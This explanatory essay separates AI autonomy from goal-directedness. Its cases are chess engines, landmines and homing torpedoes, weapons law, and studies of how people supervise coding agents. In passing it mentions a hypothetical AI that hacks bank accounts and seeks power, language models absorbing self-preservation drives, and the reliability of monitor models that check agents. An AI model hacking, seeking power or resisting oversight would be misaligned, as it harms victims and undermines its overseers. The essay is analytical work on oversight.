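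One objection to separating systems that pursue an outcome from systems that don't is that a change of label can move a model from one group to the other. For example, a developer could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. If a few lines of code then play the move with the highest grade, the classifier has become a chess player without any change to the model itself.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to grade chess moves without searching ahead. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The network learned to predict which of 128 bands each estimate fell into, and it played no games during training. When simple code played the move the network graded highest, the combined system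 reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

The network sometimes drew or even lost games from overwhelming positions. In such positions, many moves fall into the top band, and the network has no record of what it played before, so it could switch between several winning plans without completing any. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* gives the example of a king and rook against a lone king, where the grades don't distinguish the moves that lead to checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. Without Stockfish, the goal of winning predicts the program's play well until the game is nearly won, then less well. The cause is coarse grading, though, and a grader that also predicted the number of moves to checkmate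 could probably finish its games.

### The model, the loop or the use

One answer is that the goal lies in the loop, the code that turns grades into moves. If that code played the lowest-graded move instead, the engine would steer towards losing with the same network. Without code to play its moves, the network can't affect a game, so it would score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of winning.

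The loop can also add skill. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's evaluation network was rated 1992 without search and 2470 with a search of 400 simulated continuations. By the standard Elo formula, the version with search would score about 94% of the points against the version without it.

But the loop's results depend on what the model's grades measure. If a model graded moves by how far the piece travels, playing its top-graded move would produce long moves and few wins. Ruoss and colleagues' network works as a player because each grade estimates progress towards a win, and because those estimates came from Stockfish, which had searched for wins. Most of the knowledge of how to win is in the model, and the code directs it towards winning by playing the move with the highest grade.

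Another reply is based on what training selected the outputs for. Suppose a user always plays the second-ranked move. A system that chose its grades in order to win would learn to rank the best move second. The grader would still rank it first, because its training rewarded only agreement with Stockfish's estimates, regardless of how anyone used the grades. A recommender that learns from watch time could behave differently. If the app started hiding its top suggestion, and the training data credited viewing to the recommender's own ranking, retraining would eventually move the best video into second place. This difference between the two models means that acting on a model's answers doesn't automatically make the model an agent.

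Stockfish would also fail this test. If the display program kept playing Stockfish's second choice, Stockfish would search each new position normally, without allowing for the interference. The test detects a goal that extends to how the system's decisions are carried out, which is a stronger property than pursuing a win on the board. It separates the recommender and its retraining from both chess programs, but does not separate the grader from the engine. The objection is therefore right about chess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* grants part of it, accepting that code can use a language model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into each prompt and acting on the model's prediction of what a person with that goal would write.

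Abel and colleagues would say that the question of where the goal lies has no answer until someone draws a boundary. They cite a learning algorithm whose boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. The chess grader suggests a less drastic reading. The network alone and the network with its code are different systems, as with the mouse and its corrector, and only the network with its code steers a game.

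The choice of boundary also affects whether replacing a person with code makes the system more goal-directed. If someone reads the grades and plays the best move each time, that person decides to aim for a win. Replacing them with code makes the machine more autonomous, because no human has to act on each move, and more goal-directed, because the decision to aim for a win is now part of the machine. Automating Stockfish's "go" command raises only its autonomy, because the person who sent the command had no part in choosing the move.

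## Landmines, homing torpedoes and legal definitions of autonomy

Governments have had to define autonomy most carefully for weapons. Once someone has laid a landmine or launched a homing torpedo, neither weapon needs further human action, so the two are equally autonomous if autonomy is measured by counting human interventions. But the mine lies still until something presses on it, while the torpedo changes course to follow its target. Comparing them therefore helps show whether a legal definition of autonomy refers to independence from human intervention or to goal-directedness.

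### One weapon that waits and one that chases

A simple anti-personnel mine is an explosive charge under a pressure plate. Enough weight on the plate releases a striker, which sets off the detonator. The mine needs no power and has few parts that wear out, so it can stay live for decades. Mines from the Second World War were still killing people in Egypt's Western Desert more than fifty years later. A victim who triggers a mine by stepping on it is not supervising it, just as a viewer who swipes is not supervising a recommender.

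A landmine does not move toward anyone, so a soldier who takes another path is safe. It explodes when pressed, whether by a soldier or a cow, and that rule predicts all of its behavior. Someone who thought its goal was to kill soldiers would wrongly expect it to ignore the cow. The people who laid the mine had a goal, and the mine serves that goal only through where they put it.

The US Navy's first homing torpedo entered combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it near a submerged submarine, and four underwater microphones around its body picked up the propeller noise. If the sound was louder on the left, the torpedo turned left. If the microphones picked up nothing, it circled until they did. The Navy called it the Mark 24 Mine to keep secret that it was a homing torpedo.

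Anyone who knows that this weapon steers towards propeller noise can predict how it will respond if the submarine turns. Its goal is the noise, though, not enemy submarines. German crews who fired a similar torpedo had orders to dive and keep silent so that it would not home in on them, and Allied ships towed noise-makers to draw it away.

### Purpose as feedback

In January 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which uses a target-seeking torpedo as its example of a machine with a purpose of its own. Many scientists distrusted explanations by purpose because a goal lies in the future and cannot cause anything in the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues replied that the torpedo responds to its present error, the difference between where it is heading and where the target is. It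 steers to reduce that error, which engineers call negative feedback.

Suppose the submarine lies 20 degrees to the right, and each second the torpedo removes half of the remaining error. The error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If the submarine's direction also shifts by 3 degrees a second, the error follows

eₜ₊₁ = 0.5 · eₜ + 3,

which settles at 6 degrees. The torpedo keeps following but always points slightly behind. The 1943 paper contrasts this with a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. Too strong a correction is worse than a weak one. If the torpedo turned by two and a half times the error, it would go from 20 degrees off on one side to 30 on the other and then 45 on the first. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such swings to those of a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

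They also distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards any final state. By the same reasoning, the mine serves a purpose without having one. An older kind of torpedo falls in between, because it uses a gyroscope to correct its course towards a heading set by the crew. It receives no signal from the target ship, so it misses if the ship turns.

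The paper defines purposeful behaviour loosely, as behaviour that can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that almost any movement ends in some such relation. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed another difficulty, which is that a thing can seek what isn't there. A Mark 24 circling in an empty sea seems to be searching, even though it has no target and therefore no error to reduce.

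A definition of goal-directedness based on prediction works better for a torpedo in an empty sea, because the goal also predicts what the torpedo would do if a submarine arrived. Such predictions work because of feedback. A system that keeps measuring its error can correct for disturbances that nobody foresaw, and in those cases an observer can predict its behavior better from its goal than from its past track.

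### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that operators can watch and override, as long as the weapons don't need their input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

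The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire. It classes "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the targets they chose.

A homing torpedo fired at a chosen ship therefore counts as semi-autonomous, although it steers itself and nobody intervenes after launch. The same torpedo would count as autonomous if the crew fired it into a stretch of sea to attack whatever submarine it found. The difference is whether a person has already chosen the target, since the number of interventions after launch and the quality of the pursuit are the same in both cases. The directive thus measures autonomy only over the choice of target.

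Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles.

As Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out, the same hardware can count as autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but in practice an operator has had to approve each strike. Here too, changing a setting or a procedure changes the machine's autonomy without changing its goal.

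The idea of a "specific target group" is harder to apply. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a type of tank does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If each drone now looks for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander still selected the targets. This question arises only because the drones can keep pursuing the target after the situation has changed, which a straight-running torpedo cannot do. Greater goal-directedness can therefore shift the selection of targets from a person to the weapon.

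*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects that people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile. Software could soon combine reports from many sensors and select targets for hundreds of drones. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or is software commanding one. Otherwise, each drone might count as semi-autonomous because something else picked its target, even if no person did. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

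### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Once someone activates such a weapon, it strikes when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants limits on the kinds of target other autonomous weapons can strike, and on where and for how long they can operate.

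A mine fits this definition well because its target profile is anything heavy enough to press the plate, and the Red Cross has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A torpedo sent to search an area also fits, but one fired at a ship the crew has identified does not, because the crew knows its intended target. The Red Cross and the Pentagon treat homing weapons similarly but take opposite positions on mines.

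The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had put "identify" back into the text and added a paragraph to answer concerns that the word would narrow the description.

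Requiring a weapon to identify its target probably narrows the legal definition of an autonomous weapon. A pressure mine engages whoever steps on it, but it is a stretch to claim that it identifies anyone. Mines also have their own rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a separate 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines for its member states.

The group classified homing weapons in much the same way as the Pentagon. In a UN transcript, the chair records that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it only a category of target and it picks the objects within that category.

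Another UN transcript shows that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They agreed on a set of elements for an instrument but left its legal form open. The convention's review conference in November did not start treaty negotiations on these elements. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.

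### Two separate elements in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but its definition of an AI system is unusual in including both autonomy and goals. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. "For explicit or implicit objectives", the system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025.

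Under the guidelines, autonomy means some independence from human involvement, which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself, so a chess engine that waits for each "go" command would qualify.

A developer writes explicit objectives into the system, such as a loss to minimise or a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives are unstated, but an observer can deduce them from the system's behaviour. They may come from the training data or from interaction with the environment. Deducing objectives this way is close to taking the intentional stance, except that the goal need not improve anyone's predictions. The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose. For example, a company may install an assistant to help one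 department with its work, while the assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately. Similarly, the Mark 24's purpose was to sink submarines, but its objective was to approach propeller noise.

Neither element excludes many systems, and most exclusions depend on the word "infers". The guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that searches through moves and judges positions by hand-written rules, because it learned nothing from data. Stockfish, whose network learned from data, would probably count as an AI system, though it has the same objective.

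Elsewhere, the Act treats the two properties separately. It requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match the risks, the context of use and the system's level of autonomy, but not how strongly the system pursues its objectives. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the rules for high-risk systems but leave the definition unchanged.

### How people assign responsibility

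Courts often rely on common sense to decide who caused a harm, so it matters whether ordinary people's judgments of cause depend on a system's autonomy or its goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* tested this with versions of a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had each caused the losses. About 54 people read each version.

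| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Blame followed the same pattern. People held the user mainly responsible when the user had ordered the hacking, even though the AI carried it out. They shifted responsibility to the AI when it had chosen to hack. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

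The stories differ in how much the user decided beforehand, although the researchers describe them as varying autonomy while efficacy, generality and the complexity of the goal stay fixed. Nobody steps in while the AI works in any of them, so its autonomy hardly changes if measured by the number of interventions. In the last version, the AI also starts to seek power, a goal it lacks in the other versions, and treats money as a means to it. The first two rows give the clean comparison, and the deciding factor there is who chose the harmful act, much as the weapons rules depend on who chose the target.

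People's judgments also depend on whether the chooser is a human or an AI. When the researchers swapped the roles, with an AI asking a person for money and the person deciding to hack the banks, participants rated the person over 90 as a cause and the AI under 30. Even when the AI ordered the hacking, participants held the human who obeyed more responsible than the AI.

Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, people rated the tool higher than the model, at 78.4 against 68.7. The user's rating fell to 25.0, half its level when the story described a single AI. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating but barely affected the AI's. A company might therefore shift responsibility away from its customers just by describing its product as several parts.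 The results come from short fictional stories about one crime, so they show people's intuitions, not how a court would rule.

### What a rule on one property misses

A rule that applied only to goal-directed systems would cover chess engines but not landmines or other machines that, like Knight's router, do harm without pursuing a goal.

A rule that considers only autonomy covers mines but gives little guidance on making them safer, since the remedy depends on whether the weapon steers. Limits on time and place work well for mines, which do nothing to outlast them. Under the 1996 rules for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120. A weapon that reroutes around jamming and recognizes decoys needs tests against people who are trying to fool it. Directive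 3000.09 requires such tests. It also requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to stop or request operator input. These provisions restrict how persistently a weapon may pursue its target, although the directive's definition of autonomy doesn't mention persistence.

Rules about intervention also depend on someone being there to intervene. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional audit of ten AI weapons and tools under development. Officials working on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use.

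Choosing a target is a weak safeguard if the weapon steers towards something else. A crew may select a warship, but a torpedo that homes on noise will follow the loudest ship. To address this, the directive relies on crews to fire when only the chosen target is likely to be in the seeker's view. Even if that is true at launch, it may change while the torpedo is running.

Some weapons lie in wait like mines and then pursue their targets like homing torpedoes. From 1979 the US Navy had the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a capsule moored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. It could wait for months and fire without a human command. Yet the Navy classed it as a mine, and on a literal reading the later Directive 3000.09 would not apply to a new weapon of that kind.

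## Coding agents under more and less supervision

Coding agents (language model agents that write and run software) allow a closer comparison of supervision levels, because the same model can do the same task with a person approving each action or with nobody watching. Comparing a mine with a homing torpedo cannot show the effect of supervision on its own, because they are different machines. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that pressing Shift+Tab in Claude Code switches between modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews its actions.

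### One request at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on the machine, they imagine a single agent whose model, tools and computer never change. It can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it to help work out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

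| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can edit or take over anything. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause it but not take over. |
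| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only for things like a password or a yes to the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its log and switch it off. |

The levels differ in what happens when an article is behind a paywall. At level 1, the user does the searching and has to deal with the paywall. At level 2, the agent reports the problem, and the user decides to skip the article. At level 3, the agent asks for sign-in details that only the user has. At level 4, it also asks for logins, but it ignores any article it still can't open. At level 5, it has nobody to ask, so it changes its plan.

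At level 5, Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that keeps working on an obstacle until it gets past it, or changes its approach to avoid it. One way to test for goal-directedness is to block a system's usual route and look for this behaviour. But an agent that skipped every article it couldn't access and handed in a thin report would need just as little from its user. Moving from level 4 to level 5 can therefore change both autonomy and goal-directedness, whether or not long unattended work requires such persistence.

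The user in this scheme may also be another AI agent. An agent that takes orders from a second agent at every step is at level 1, even if no human has intervened in its work.

The levels are hard to use outside the example. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) included them in a draft survey of developers who work with coding agents, but people who tested the draft found the options slow and difficult to interpret. In the final version, developers rated autonomy from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

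### Who decides how autonomous an agent is

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability and environment, so agents don't have to become more autonomous as they become more capable. Developers can require a capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak agent run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

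They support this with an example about safety testing. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails the same test because nobody is there to approve one step. If a single click from a user would let the level 4 agent earn money too, the risks are similar, but a tester who looked only at unaided success would call the level 4 agent safer.

The argument is more convincing for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can add an approval step to any agent, but if an agent often loses track of its task, removing every approval step means it works unsupervised and does the job badly. Developers decide how often an agent has to ask for approval, but its capability limits what it can usefully do without asking.

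The autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose doesn't separate an agent's permission to work alone from its ability to do so. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user becomes more involved in each further round until it passes. The kind of help it needed determines its autonomy level. One agent might fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval, and another because it isn't good enough to manage alone, but both could be assigned the same level.

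How much autonomy a coding agent has also depends on its user. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The rest includes measurement error and differences in how each developer treats particular activities. Just over half of the developers gave agents high autonomy for testing, but 12% supervised them closely even there. The ratings are self-reported, and most of the developers used several agents, so the survey doesn't hold the model fixed.

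A model's training also affects how autonomously it works. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asks such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question returns control to a person, so the agent lowers its own autonomy by asking.

### Why agency is not goal-directedness

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. In one of their examples, an agent can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. It has high autonomy and little agency. Another agent has many tools but asks its user for feedback to make sure its next actions are right, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

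The two agents differ in their supervision and in their affordances (the actions open to them). Affordances are closer to Dung's efficacy than to goal-directedness. A chess engine can only choose moves, yet it pursues a win relentlessly. An agent with a browser, a terminal and an email account could use all three without working towards anything. Comparing the two coding agents therefore shows that developers can vary supervision and tools separately, but not whether they can vary supervision and goals separately.

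The calculator agent probably has little goal-directedness as well, but that is because its task is to compute sums with fixed answers, which leaves it no further result to bring about. Giving it a web browser would immediately increase its agency but would not by itself give it anything to pursue.

### How long Claude Code runs

Feng and colleagues' agent is hypothetical. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code to see how much autonomy people give a real agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

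The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell a little.

The rise was smooth across Anthropic's releases of new models. The company concludes that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that users also came to trust the agent more, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from product improvements. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

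Anthropic cites as evidence of the overhang an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half the time tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with a 45-minute turn is loose. METR's figure is the time a human would need, whereas a turn is the time the agent takes, and an agent might finish five hours of human work in twenty minutes without stopping.

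Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy for similar reasons. Turns get shorter when the model is faster or when an agent divides its work among several helpers running at once. One version of Claude generates text 2.5 times as fast as the standard version. If generating text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the faster version would finish the same steps in 18 minutes with the same human involvement. More ambitious tasks make turns longer, while an influx of inexperienced users tends to make them shorter, and the measured length combines all these effects.

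Counting interventions avoids the problem of speed but has other problems. Among Anthropic's staff in late 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the agent needing less help, but the product and the users' habits were also changing. Only a controlled comparison, like the one between Data-to-paper's two modes, could show how much of the success depended on the supervision.

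### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every Claude Code action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A new user who checks each action beforehand rarely needs to stop the agent halfway through. An experienced user lets it work and steps in when something goes wrong. The total number of interventions can then fall even though one kind becomes more common. Suppose that each turn contains ten actions that need approval, and that users approve them all by hand unless they have switched on automatic approval. New users then make

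0.8 × 10 + 0.05 = 8.05

interventions per turn, and experienced users make

0.6 × 10 + 0.09 = 6.09.

The rise in interruptions barely affects the total.

Experience may not explain the whole change. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change could be people adjusting the settings to suit them. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been more trusting than others from the start.

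Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own products on its models. People were involved in 87% of tool calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

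### Routine checks and bug fixes

The heartbeat checks that Claude rated 8.0 for autonomy averaged only 1.1 for risk, on a scale where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences. They are a good example of unattended work that involves little goal-directedness, because each check is complete whatever the agent finds.

Installing bug fixes in live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. This work does have a goal, a working application, and an agent might have to try several ways of reaching it. The work with the clearer goal therefore received the lower autonomy score.

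The evidence is thin, though. Claude judged each tool call from its context without fixed criteria, and Anthropic could not link a call from one of these products to the rest of the agent's work. If a check revealed a fault and the agent went on to repair it, the agent would then have a goal, but the average for heartbeat checks would not show this.

### Longer runs and automatic approval in 2026

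Newer figures show people giving agents much more to do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, added up across agents running in parallel. That figure had grown by nearly 88% since early April.

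A total of 71 hours could mean three agents running almost around the clock or 28 agents running for two and a half hours each, and it doesn't show how often anyone stepped in. The researchers also counted gaps of up to 30 minutes, so the total probably includes some time agents spent waiting for a person's answer.

The requested tasks also grew larger. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual customers who made at least one request in a month estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Like METR's figure, this measures task size rather than supervision, since someone could supervise every step of an eight-hour task.

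*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even if employees did nothing but supervise, each hour of agent work would get at most ten minutes of one person's undivided attention. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Interventions may become rarer because people have no time for them, even if the agents are no better at working alone.

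Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless users had chosen another default. In October, the company began extending this default to most Claude apps. In auto mode, an automatic check blocks actions that look risky, and Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed.

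This is autonomy as a design decision on a large scale. Changing one default removed many human approvals without changing the model. The system around the model now includes an automatic reviewer that does part of what the user used to do. The reviewer is meant to rule out actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment, so it gives the agent no new outcome to pursue.

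### Who does the steering

Before the change, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Permission prompts were mostly a formality, and users corrected the agent when they reviewed its plans. Anthropic suspects that many users were approving prompts by reflex. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Removing approvals that people give without reading makes the agent nominally more autonomous but doesn't change the work it does.

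Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more directly at who decides what. Claude read about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the important decisions in each, and attributed them to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. So in most of this work, a person set the goal and the agent mostly decided how to reach it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, five for novices and twelve for experts. People who know a subject well can give an agent more autonomy just by writing better instructions.

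Claude took the most actions per prompt, about 16, in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. This difference doesn't show that autonomy and goal-directedness increase together, because making more of the plan isn't the same as pursuing its outcome more persistently. An agent can persist with a target someone else chose, or quickly abandon one it chose itself. The kind of task could also explain the difference, since a vague request both leaves more of the plan to Claude and takes more steps. The analysis also excludes non-interactive use, where supervision is probably lightest.

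A coding agent may influence a decision even when a person makes it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use a coding agent to study a dataset and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices of method and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts went along with the agent on 86% of the choices of method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

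Counting the decisions would attribute these choices to the analysts, although a coin flip had largely determined them. This is the reverse of the random mouse with a perfect corrector, where the person did all the steering. The experiment shows that counting human acts can fail to reveal what is directing the work, even when people are present at every important choice. It doesn't show that the agent had a goal of its own, because the researchers had told it which options to favour.

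Interventions that do redirect an agent are also ambiguous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. An agent heading in the wrong direction could be pursuing a mistaken goal with great persistence or drifting, and a count of interventions treats both cases the same.

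None of these studies measured goal-directedness, so they can't show whether it changed as supervision fell. A coding agent would be well suited to testing this. Researchers could give the same model the same tasks in manual and auto mode, and choose one outcome in advance, such as a program that passes its tests. The score would be how much better than chance that outcome predicts the agent's proposed actions, divided by the number of decisions. Researchers would score each action as the agent proposed it, before any person or automatic check responded. In manual mode, the supervisor would approve everything, so that no corrections entered the score. If the scores matched, the approvals would have worked like the lever in the maze. If they differed, the model would be behaving differently when it had to ask for approval.

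## The Scientist AI: a proposal to build a capable system without goals

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The check is only as reliable as that second model, which might have goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a checker that has none. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world in depth without preferring any outcome. Unlike a backup job, which also has no goals, the Scientist AI would know enough to pursue a goal skilfully if it had one.

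### Three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, the same meaning it has in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

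A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, so weakening any one of these three pillars should make it less dangerous. An intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances has no reason to use them in any particular direction if it has no goals. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. Autonomy is not one of the pillars, so under this account a system with few affordances and no goals could still run unsupervised.

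The test for a preference is stricter than it first appears. Even a classifier has a goal if its training counts errors on one class double. Suppose that a rain forecaster's training gives rainy days double weight. Where the evidence supports a probability p, the forecast with the best expected score is

2p / (1 + p),

so the forecaster says 33% when it should say 20%. It can't make it rain, and on MacDermott and colleagues' measure it would score 0 for the goal of rain. But its answers lean in one direction for a reason other than the evidence, and people who act on them will lean the same way. LawZero wants to exclude this kind of bias as well as outright steering.

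### Recording who said what

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, entertain or get something done. Bengio thinks a model trained to imitate such text also picks up human drives, such as self-preservation. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, converted into a different form. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this conversion contextualization.

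The Scientist AI treats measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs as facts. It treats almost everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the system can safely learn from "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", because that statement is true even though Ptolemy's claim is false.

The system then has to explain why people said these things. For each claim, it must consider whether the claim is true, along with other possible causes, such as the speaker's beliefs or motives. Suppose a thousand members of a flat-Earth society post that the Earth is flat, and would have done so whatever its shape. The posts are then equally likely whether or not the Earth is flat, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds that it is. Training an ordinary language model on the same posts makes it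 more likely to repeat them.

The separation also lets users ask both what a doctor would probably say about a drug and whether the drug works. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that ordinary language models can answer only the first kind of question, because they are trained to predict what people write.

### From a probability to a released answer

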